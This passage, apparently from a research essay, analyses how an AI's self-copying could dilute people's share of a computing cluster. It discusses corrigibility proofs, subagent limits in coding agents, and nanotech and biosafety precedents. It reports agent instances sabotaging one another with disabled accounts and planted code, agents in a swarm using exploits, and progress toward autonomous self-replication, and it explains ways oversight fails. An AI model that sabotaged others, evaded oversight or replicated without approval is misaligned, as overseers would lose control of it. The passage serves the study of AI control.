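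Stronger evidence comes from a deliberate test in which Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Instances of every model tested sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or planting malicious code that appeared to be another agent's. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in victory by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Some Mythos 5 instances held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

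So identical weights don't guarantee shared goals, and conflicting instructions can be enough to make copies work against each other. But copies can also conform to each other very easily. 凤凰网 describes another case from the August report, where several agents had to find training data that could make a model misbehave without human reviewers noticing. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused the task too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm in which an OpenAI agent used exploits that other agents had suggested. It reports no evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the swarm, and suggests that the agents may have been easy to influence because they were already misbehaving.

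Conflict between copies doesn't change the people's share of the cluster, but it matters to the copies and to whoever relies on their work. Bloc treatment makes copies share a limited budget, much like the arrangement that led to conflict between the Mythos 5 agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing job queues flooded a bandwidth-limited system with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A bloc therefore needs its own rule for dividing its share, such as a fixed quota for each task.

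Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to sort themselves into groups with common goals if AI-run companies, which they call A-corps, own the money and computing power. The AIs in charge of an A-corp would want to share control only with AIs they trusted, because a disloyal one could take the assets. A-corps that trusted the wrong AIs would tend to go bankrupt. These pressures might produce blocs with fewer internal conflicts.

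### Votes for minds that can be copied

Treating copies as one bloc is harder to defend if they have moral standing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a principle of non-discrimination, under which two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. A rule that gives a copy 1/900 of a vote because of who made it seems to conflict with this principle.

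They argue, however, that minds with equal status needn't always get equal treatment. If somebody mass-produces copies illegally, a society might limit the copies' political power to deter others and contain the effects. This exception is narrower than bloc treatment, which would also pool lawful copies. It leaves open how to pool the copies' votes. If the original cast a single vote for all of them, copies that disagreed would have no say, whereas 900 fractional votes adding up to one would let them vote differently.

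Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that related instances of an AI might share responsibility, a reputation or intellectual property. The law holds people responsible for what they did years ago, and two instances of an AI may be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 60. If the members of a group are willing to sacrifice themselves for its goal, threatening one of them won't deter the rest, so penalties may have to target the group's goal or its creator.

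### Several creators

Suppose Ana and the AI jointly create an agent. If the agent belongs to both blocs and this merges them, Ana has to share 1% of the cluster with the AI, its 899 copies and the new agent. A few jointly created agents could merge most of the cluster into one bloc. The AI could exploit this by offering to help people create agents, then outnumbering them within the merged bloc.

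It would be safer to keep the blocs separate and let the new agent draw on both. Ana and the AI might each contribute half of the new agent's capacity from their own shares, and the agent would have no vote of its own. This works for anything divisible, provided the creators record their contributions at the start, but it works less well for responsibility because either creator could blame the other for what the agent did.

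### Leaving the bloc

After ten years with a new owner, a copy may have nothing in common with its creator except its origin. Keeping it in the creator's bloc forever would be like counting a company as part of a group that sold it long ago. But if copies can leave the bloc easily, the AI can make 899 of them and wait until they no longer count as part of its bloc.

Suppose each independent AI may release one copy a year, and each copy gets its own share of the cluster and the same right to release copies. After ten years, one AI has become 1,024, and the people are left with 9% of the cluster. If the AI and all its descendants may release only one copy a year between them, there are 11 independent AIs after ten years, and the people keep 90%.

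A copy could also stop counting as part of the cluster once it behaved independently, just as a subsidiary that acts independently can be treated as separate from its parent company under Akzo Nobel. But a creator could train its copies to disagree about things that don't matter so that they seem independent. Even real conflict would be weak evidence of independence, since the instances in Anthropic's experiment often made peace after fighting for hours.

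A stricter rule would let a copy leave one bloc only by joining another. For example, Ana could buy a copy from the AI and run it on her own share. The number of shares would stay the same however often copies moved between blocs. The AI could still pay Ana to take copies that remained loyal to it, but those copies could use only the capacity she was willing to give up.

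## Requiring approval and inherited limits when an agent is created

A designer who uses fees, attribution or bloc treatment lets an AI create agents and counts the results afterward. The designer can also restrict creation itself.

### Successors that accept shutdown

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky published *Corrigibility*, a paper about AIs that let people correct them. As Nayebi paraphrases its five criteria, a corrigible AI

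- shuts down when asked
- doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button
- doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it
- builds only subagents and successors that also respect shutdown commands
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Without the fourth criterion, an AI could accept shutdown after starting a copy that wouldn't. But the criterion allows any number of successors, as long as each one obeys.

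### Five objectives that every new agent inherits

Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where an AI could tamper with its reward or earn some by causing a catastrophe. He therefore uses five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the AI scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
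2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that its off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses points under a version of AUP based on its beliefs about the world.
5. The task: it earns between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen to preserve the ranking. In a simple case where B is 1, the weights could be 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The AI would then lose 16 points by acting without approval, and could gain at most 13 in return from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined.

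In the version with many rounds, creating an agent is an explicit action, spawn(θ), where θ is the new agent's source code, weights or prompt. The state of the world includes a list of all active subagents, in which 899 identical copies would appear 899 times. Each new agent inherits all five objectives, so it must also wait for approval and pass the objectives on to any agent it creates.

Nayebi represents a gradual loss of human control with a meter, L, that runs from 0 to 1:

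L_{t+1} = min(1, L_t + η(a_t) + ξ_t).

Here η(a_t) is the risk that the designer assigns to the action in round t, and ξ_t is random noise with mean zero. If each copy carried a risk of 0.001, making 899 of them would raise the meter from 0 to about 0.9. But his definition of corrigibility forbids any action that raises the expected reading above what doing nothing would give. This rules out even the first copy unless the designer assigns copying zero risk, in which case all 899 are allowed.

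### What the main theorem guarantees

Nayebi's Theorem 3 allows for errors in how the AI has learned its objectives and in how well it plans. Over T rounds, the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact that the fourth objective penalizes is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

ε_ctrl is the planning error, ε_model is the learning error, and γ is the discount on later rewards. C is smaller when the gaps between the weights leave a larger safety margin. The probability is zero if both errors are zero.

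The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed everything the AI could gain or lose in later rounds, so the AI must discount future rewards heavily. Nayebi puts the highest workable discount factor, γ, at 1/3 in the simplest case, but his conditions imply that it must be below 1/9. The margin for low impact can't exceed that objective's weight, while the reward at stake in a single later round is more than eight times that weight, because the three higher-priority objectives all weigh more. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 in their AUP experiments. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow higher values, but doesn't work out how this would fit with the weights.

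With γ below 1/9, the last factor in the formula grows more than ninefold each round. After ten rounds it exceeds 400 million, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny.

The guarantee about the control meter is weak too. If the AI commits none of these failures and follows the rule about the meter, the probability that the reading ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since λ can't be more than 1, this bound is at least 99.5% for 100 rounds.

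The theorem also compares the AI's usefulness to people with the result of shutting it down immediately. Let g be the lowest task reward that the AI can expect in any round while it behaves safely. The theorem guarantees a net benefit only if g is at least B, the highest possible reward, so the AI would have to do perfectly in every round and make no errors in learning or planning. The condition is this strict because the proof allows for immediate shutdown being worth B. If shutdown were worth nothing and the AI made no errors, g would only have to be zero or more.

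The people in charge must also refuse whenever shutdown looks better than the proposed action. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who always says yes to an AI that asks permission and tells the truth but still does harm every time.

### Testing whether an agent will ever misbehave

An attacker might overwrite the inherited objectives, so it would be useful to have a test that could tell whether any given agent would ever misbehave. Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no such test can exist. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program stops. A test that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

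People can still prove properties of particular agents or restricted classes of agents. For example, they can easily check that a new agent's files are identical to those of an approved one.

They can also test any agent over a fixed number of steps, because a simulation of that length always ends. Nayebi argues that auditors could do this in a reasonable time without seeing a company's weights or its users' records. But an agent that misbehaves only after the test ends would pass. His procedure also counts an agent as safe if its estimated rate of misbehavior is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass. A lower threshold and more runs would catch more of these agents.

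### A thousand obedient copies

The main weakness of inheritance is that it limits what each descendant does but not how many there are. Suppose the AI in the cluster proposes 899 copies with all five objectives, and its supervisor approves them. Although every copy tells the truth, waits for approval and accepts shutdown, the people's share falls to 10%.

In Nayebi's game, the supervisor can refuse an action only by shutting the AI down. A supervisor who wanted at most ten copies would have to shut the AI down when it asked for an eleventh. A practical system would need a way to refuse a single request. It should also show the supervisor the total number of copies at each request, since each additional copy takes less from the people than the one before.

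Approval gets less reliable as the copies multiply, because each copy has to ask for approval too. If 900 AIs each made one request an hour, the supervisor would have to answer 15 a minute. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's "span of control", the number of workers one person can manage effectively. They say it is crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many mistakes.

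The failure probability in Theorem 3 also applies to a single AI. If each AI had a 0.1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one of the 900 failed would be 59%. Copies with the same weights are more likely to fail together. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny. They warn that a subtly harmful request can pass along a chain of delegation through every agent whose filters it doesn't trigger. If the agents are copies, a request that gets past the first will probably get past the rest.

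Whether the low-impact objective would count the copies depends on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses. In this version of AUP, each goal gives the state of the world a score from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the average change in these scores over one round. Nayebi's proofs don't depend on a particular choice of goals. His example goals are a working off-switch and a preserved power supply, and the copies affect neither.

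| Auxiliary goal | Change after one copy | Change after 899 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| The off-switch works | 0 | 0 |
| The power supply is on | 0 | 0 |
| The people's joint share of the cluster | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| No more than ten subagents are running (1 if true, 0 if false) | 0 | 1 |

Because low impact ranks above the task, even a small penalty can determine what the AI does. If the designer used the people's share as a goal, and set the weights so that no task reward could outweigh the smallest change in it, the AI wouldn't make even one useful copy. The goal about ten subagents would let the AI create up to ten helpers. Unlike a penalty on the number of agents, this limit would hold for any gain up to B. With either method, the count would have to include all the first AI's descendants.

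The goal based on the people's share also has a timing problem. If the cluster divides its capacity only at midnight, the share doesn't change in the round when the AI registers its copies, so the AI isn't penalized for creating them. When the share does change, the AI is penalized even if a new colleague caused the change, because this version of AUP compares the world with one in which nothing has changed. A goal based on the number of subagents reflects each copy immediately.

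### Exact copies and altered successors

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AIs to be neutral about when people shut them down. He accepts that it is hard to ensure such an AI always prefers to create subagents that people can shut down, but gives two reasons for optimism.

A neutral AI can copy itself exactly by duplicating its parameters, and the copy will be neutral too. To make a capable successor that resists shutdown, it would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then face its own alignment problem of getting the successor to do what it wanted. People could also watch for this one activity more easily than for every form of resistance to shutdown. A neutral AI won't give up anything to avoid an earlier shutdown, so it wouldn't give up anything to hide its attempts to create other agents.

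The first argument is convincing for copies that keep both the weights and the instructions, but an AI can make an altered successor without training anything. In Anthropic's tests, instances of the same model sabotaged one another when they had conflicting instructions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically rewrites the tools, memory and subagent settings around a model. An AI could also start an existing model that has different dispositions. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, can already pass work to remote agents, including ones built by other companies.

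The second argument works only if creating an agent secretly is harder than creating one openly. If nobody logs background processes, an AI can start a hidden agent as easily as a visible one. Neither argument limits the number of agents, since the ease of copying also means that 899 copies take little effort to make.

### How coding agents start subagents

Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026, using a circulated snapshot for Claude Code. Nine could run subagents, one of them through an extension. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) studied a different sample of 13 open-source agents and found that five could run subagents.

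The model usually decides when to create a subagent. OpenAI's Codex gives the model full control over when to do so, what task to assign and when to collect the results, according to Rombaut. In the later version of Codex that Barbaste and colleagues examined, users could turn delegation off, allow it only on explicit request, or let the model delegate on its own initiative. In OpenCode, the model chooses among specialist agents with permissions fixed by the software.

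| System | What a subagent may do | Limits on creating more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Under a coordinator, use 16 listed tools | Subagents can start subagents |
| Codex | Act within its parent's sandbox and rules | Limited depth |
| Hermes | Use only tools its parent has, minus six | Three at once and one level, by default |
| Mistral Vibe | Run only as a designated subagent type | One at a time, one level |
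| OpenCode | Act within its parent's prohibitions and its own permissions | No nesting by default, but no depth limit if a user allows it |
| Pi (extension) | Use the tools in its definition | Four at once, up to eight tasks per call, no depth limit |

Claude Code's background subagents can't ask the user for permission, so the software blocks any action that would need it. The user therefore controls what the subagents do, but not how many there are.

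Limits on depth and on children per agent can still allow a large total number of agents. If each agent may have four children and the chain may extend five levels below the first agent, the first agent can have 1,364 descendants.

Subagents don't always get narrower permissions than their parents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in several permission modes. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write files outside its workspace exactly when its parent could. Inheritance kept subagents from exceeding their parents' write access, but it also gave that access to subagents that didn't need it.

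The largest swarms may be bigger than necessary. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models organize groups of subagents. Kimi K2.5, which can run up to 100 subagents, ran the most in parallel on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Some systems keep the records that attribution would need. Codex stores which agent started which and labels the messages between agents. OpenCode records the parent of each subagent's session, and OpenHands keeps a separate log for each subagent. Hermes has no append-only audit log (one whose past entries nobody can change).

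### Lending a budget to a new agent

If a creator gives each new agent a copy of its spending limit, the total allowed spending grows with every agent. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running small models as agents, shows the difference between copying a limit and dividing it. Each subagent gets half its parent's step limit, but the parent's time limit is divided by the number of subtasks. If a parent with 100 steps and an hour creates ten subagents, one for each subtask, they get a combined 500 steps and one hour.

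*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed at Amazon in which a parent agent must lend each child part of its own budget of model calls. An agent with 1,000 calls could lend ten to each of 50 children and keep 500, and the software would refuse any loan larger than what the agent had left. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. Each child's permissions must also fall within its parent's, and a human gives the first agent in the chain its permissions.

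The right to create agents is a separate permission with three levels. An agent either cannot create others, can create only helpers that retire when their call ends, or can create lasting children. A designer could therefore allow temporary code reviewers but forbid persistent copies without defining what counts as an agent. The software also records every agent and its parent, and retiring an agent retires all its descendants.

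Eisenach and colleagues use machine-checked proofs to show that a child agent's permissions never exceed its parent's when it starts, and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. They also prove that a family of agents can't use more than its original budget, but this proof covers only one batch of loans, so later loans and repayments need further proof.

An agent with permission to create others doesn't need a person's approval each time, because the software treats creation as an action whose scope somebody has already limited. With 1,000 calls, it could start 899 children and lend one call to each. One call is too little for most work but might be enough to register an account or cast a vote. To prevent this in the cluster, the designer could let the AI lend its account but not duplicate it, so that a copy could use the account only while its creator gave it up.

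## Bans on self-replication in nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI

Inherited permissions and lent budgets apply to copies that somebody has authorized. Nanotechnologists and biologists have worried more that something will copy itself and nobody will be able to stop it. Their rules are the nearest precedent for restricting creation itself.

### Gray goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, molecule by molecule. He warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," because artificial "bacteria" of this kind could outcompete real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People soon called this scenario gray goo.

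Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put numbers on the warning. He calculated that the smallest machine able to live off plants and animals would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines. Starting from a single machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, reaching that mass takes

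log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 109 doublings,

or about three hours.

Wind and heat would slow the machines down. If they drifted on the wind, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one release site, or less from many sites. Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines gives off about 100 megajoules. If the last doubling took five or six hours, the Earth's surface would reach roughly 1,000 kelvin, and the material the machines feed on would burn. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months, which would give people time to detect them and respond.

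This reassurance depends on the energy figure. Drexler thought a process a thousand times more efficient was possible in theory. The last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without bringing water to the boil. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he thought such machines very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be hard to build.

He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on hardware experiments with "autonomous foraging replicators". He exempted living organisms, which already had their own rules, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparatory work.

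### Factories without free replicators

In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, brought Drexler and others together to draft rules for the field. The main rule in the June 2000 version of the institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

The guidelines suggest several ways to ensure this. A machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that no natural environment contains, or it could carry no instructions of its own and wait for a broadcast signal. It could have a termination date. Its blueprint could be encrypted so that any copying error would make all of it meaningless, which would prevent evolution. Replicating systems should also leave audit trails.

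*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Under this definition, a machine that gets its instructions by broadcast isn't an autonomous replicator, no matter how many copies people make with it.

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful manufacturing needs no free replicators. Drexler (2004) explained to a wider audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems which don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. A factory could fix its molecular machines in place and give each one a single job, like the robots on an assembly line. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb removed from its socket.

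If they are right, industry would lose little by giving up free replicators. But production could still grow exponentially, as the paper's title suggests, because factories could make more factories. The ban would stop machines from multiplying on their own, but it would not limit how many an owner could build.

The guidelines are voluntary, and there is little evidence about compliance. In Jacobstein's version, professionals, companies and governments score their own compliance from 0 to 5. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the first company to support the guidelines was Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle both worked. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating devices, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Nobody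 has yet built a machine that the main rule would forbid, so the rule hasn't had a real test.

Freitas and Merkle wanted a narrower, legally binding ban on artificial replicators that could survive mutation and evolve, or that competed with living things for resources.

### Bacteria that need a supplied nutrient

Biologists faced the problem earlier because their materials already copied themselves. In 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, meaning host organisms that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

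The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. In the stronger containment class of bacterial host, known as EK2, the guidelines allowed fewer than one cell in 100 million to survive, or to pass the inserted DNA to another organism, under specified test conditions. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss made the first approved EK2 host, a strain of *E. coli* that burst without a supply of diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall.

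A natural nutrient is an imperfect barrier, since bacteria may find it outside the laboratory or recover the ability to make it. In 2015 Farren Isaacs and colleagues at Yale reported a stronger barrier. They used *E. coli* in which one of the three-letter "words" of the genetic code had been freed up. They assigned this word to an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature and inserted the word into several essential genes, so the cells couldn't finish vital proteins unless somebody supplied the amino acid. This dependence is very similar to the one on an artificial vitamin in the Foresight guidelines. The researchers tested about 10¹¹ cells of their best strains without the amino acid and found none growing after 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid.

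Even these rates don't make numbers irrelevant. Ten liters of a dense culture, at a billion cells per milliliter, contain 10¹³ cells.

| Escape rate per cell | Expected escapees from ten liters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁸, the EK2 limit | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10¹¹, about the lowest rate the 2015 test could detect | 100 |

These are laboratory rates, and most escapees would probably die in soil or water, where they would compete with wild microbes. But a rate that is safe for a test tube may be unsafe for a factory, which grows far more cells. The current guidelines (NIH 2024) do set one threshold by quantity, requiring approval from a local biosafety committee before any experiment with more than ten liters of culture begins.

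Otherwise the guidelines mostly regulate kinds of organism and conditions of work. They set out alternative combinations of physical and biological safeguards, so a laboratory can partly make up for less of one with more of the other. They also apply to every molecule copied from an altered one, so a scientist can't avoid them by working with the copies. Gene drives, which spread a genetic element through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would, are listed separately among the experiments that need a committee's approval.

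### Who has to comply

An institution that receives NIH support for any research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA must follow the NIH guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects funded by others. If one project breaks the rules, the institution can lose NIH funding for all such research or have to get NIH approval before starting any of it. Organizations not bound by the guidelines can follow them voluntarily.

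The Foresight Institute and Jacobstein both cite the guidelines as a success because privately funded researchers kept voluntarily submitting their plans for review. Neither gives figures, and both were looking for a precedent for self-regulation. Outsiders can now check a little more, because institutions have had to publish the membership of their biosafety committees since June 2025, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

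One old ban did change what researchers did. Freitas and Merkle quote an account in which US authorities prohibited the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories after the invention of an oil-eating bacterium. The ban delayed the cleanup of oil pollution by microbes for a few years, until scientists developed improved strains without genetic engineering and could release useful replicators while obeying the ban.

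NIH may soon replace the guidelines. It published a draft of the new policy on 19 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A timeline from NIH (2026) scheduled the final version for the fall.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for restrictions on mirror bacteria that were stricter than containment. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and natural enzymes might fail to recognize it or break it down, so it could spread like an invasive species and infect a wide range of plants and animals.

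The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in biological containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. They did not ask for an end to research on mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting medicines.

It is hard to decide where research towards mirror life should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be useful for making mirror drugs but would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November, when Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, described work on detecting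 it.

CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the warning about mirror biology, but that response is not a law. On 28 July 2026, the US government issued a policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research, which NIH said it was working to implement (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). A Ukrainian news article, *Создание "зеркальных" организмов*, links this policy to mirror organisms and describes possible restrictions on them. This is weak evidence for a binding ban.

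### Forbidding a combination

Apart from the call on mirror life, these rules mostly forbid a combination of properties. Something is dangerous if it copies itself, can do so without supplies from people, and can reach an open environment. Designers can usually make it acceptable by removing one of these properties.

| Rule | What it targets | What it allows | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guidelines | Machines that could copy themselves in an uncontrolled environment | Machines that need an artificial vitamin or a broadcast signal | Voluntary |
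| Freitas's moratorium | Nonbiological machines that copy themselves and forage | Software simulations | Proposal only |
| NIH guidelines | Work with altered organisms without suitable containment | Copying under approved conditions | Binding on institutions with NIH support for such research |
| Call on mirror life | Any mirror organism, even a contained one | Research on mirror molecules | Depends on scientists, funders and governments |

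The rules seldom set a numerical limit because replication is exponential. In Freitas's example, releasing a thousand machines instead of one would save only about ten of the 109 doublings, so limiting how many machines people may release would achieve almost nothing unless the limit were zero. If the machines need a vitamin, however, whoever supplies it also controls how many there can be.

The same arithmetic means that a ban works only if almost nobody breaks it. The Foresight Institute observes that if 99.99% of developers obeyed a ban, the other 0.01% could still build the technology. It uses this to argue against overly strict rules, which might drive research underground. Breaking a limit on accounts in the computing cluster would do less harm, since an AI that registered three copies too many would take only a little from everybody else.

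None of these rules would cover the 899 copies. The copies run only on capacity the cluster supplies, stay inside it, and could be deleted by an administrator, so they lack two of the three dangerous properties. The supply of capacity doesn't limit their number either, because the cluster gives an equal share to anyone who registers.

### Red lines for AI

In 2017 another meeting at Asilomar produced a set of principles for AI. One is that systems that replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 went further, proposing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their proposal covered building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies, so an AI couldn't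 avoid the rule by training a successor. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and the campaign gave a ban on unauthorized self-replication as an example.

These calls are not binding. In the Beijing proposal, human approval serves the same purpose as the artificial vitamin. The AI in the cluster would violate the proposal by making even one copy without approval. If a supervisor approved all 899 copies, the AI would stay within the red line, but people would still have 10% of the capacity left.

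Legislation covers copying in less detail. The introduction to the European Union's AI Act lists models copying themselves or training other models among possible systemic risks. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks, but the Act doesn't prohibit replication. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it largely lets them choose the thresholds.

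Those thresholds have become looser on this point. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, classed a model as a critical risk if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. The April 2025 version moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting a level that triggers safeguards. This category again combines replication with other abilities, including surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.

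Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that showed early signs of autonomous replication. According to the website Live in the Future, version 3.0 dropped self-replication as a threshold in early 2026. A voluntary threshold gives less protection if the company can remove it before a model crosses it, though a company might have good reasons to remove one, such as expecting models to cross other thresholds first.

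AI models have meanwhile come closer to self-replication. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models and found that they couldn't yet perform every component of replication. Live in the Future reports that by May 2026 the research group Palisade had recorded an 81% success rate. The conditions were favorable, since Palisade told the agents to replicate, gave them deliberately vulnerable targets and let them act without human review. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic report (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), concludes that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices.

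### Where the analogy fails

Until now, the need for expensive hardware has worked a little like an artificial vitamin, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. A model that can run only in a data center depends on people who can switch it off. If Zhou and Freeman are right, small models will soon lose this dependence. The gray goo rule works because engineers can choose a vitamin that nature doesn't contain, but processors and electricity are available almost everywhere an AI might go.

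A developer could still keep the weights encrypted and make each instance depend on a short-lived key from the developer's servers, much as a machine depends on its broadcast signal. This might work for models that never leave the developer's control, but it can't work for models with openly published weights, because anyone can run those without a key.

Escape rates are harder to apply to AI. A bacterium escapes through an accident such as a mutation, so a test on 10¹¹ cells is good evidence about the next 10¹¹. An AI can look for a way out or persuade a person to help it, and copies with the same weights may all find the same way out. No practical test could run an AI agent 10¹¹ times, and a low failure rate in one setting might not hold in another.

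The greatest difference is that copying software takes little effort and is a normal part of using it. A company that serves a model to millions of customers runs many copies at once, so a rule against AI systems that can be copied would ban the whole industry.

This difference is one of degree, though. As Freitas and Merkle point out, people have always depended on replicators, including crops, farm animals, yeast and, since 1982, engineered bacteria that make insulin. Biologists responded to the risk by distinguishing between bacteria in an approved tank and bacteria outside it, rather than by banning copying, and AI designers could draw a similar distinction. Phoenix and Drexler's argument also applies fairly well to AI, because a subagent can do useful work on the capacity its creator lends it without being able to move its weights to a machine it hasn't been assigned.

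A ban on that second ability would restrict developers little and would address the most dangerous kind of created agent. However, it would need a definition of authorization, and whether software has exceeded its authorization is much less clear than whether bacteria have escaped a tank. A user who gives an agent a password and tells it to finish a job may not have thought about copies. Regulators would have to decide whether the agent may start a copy on the user's second computer, on a rented server, or on the account of a colleague who once shared a login.
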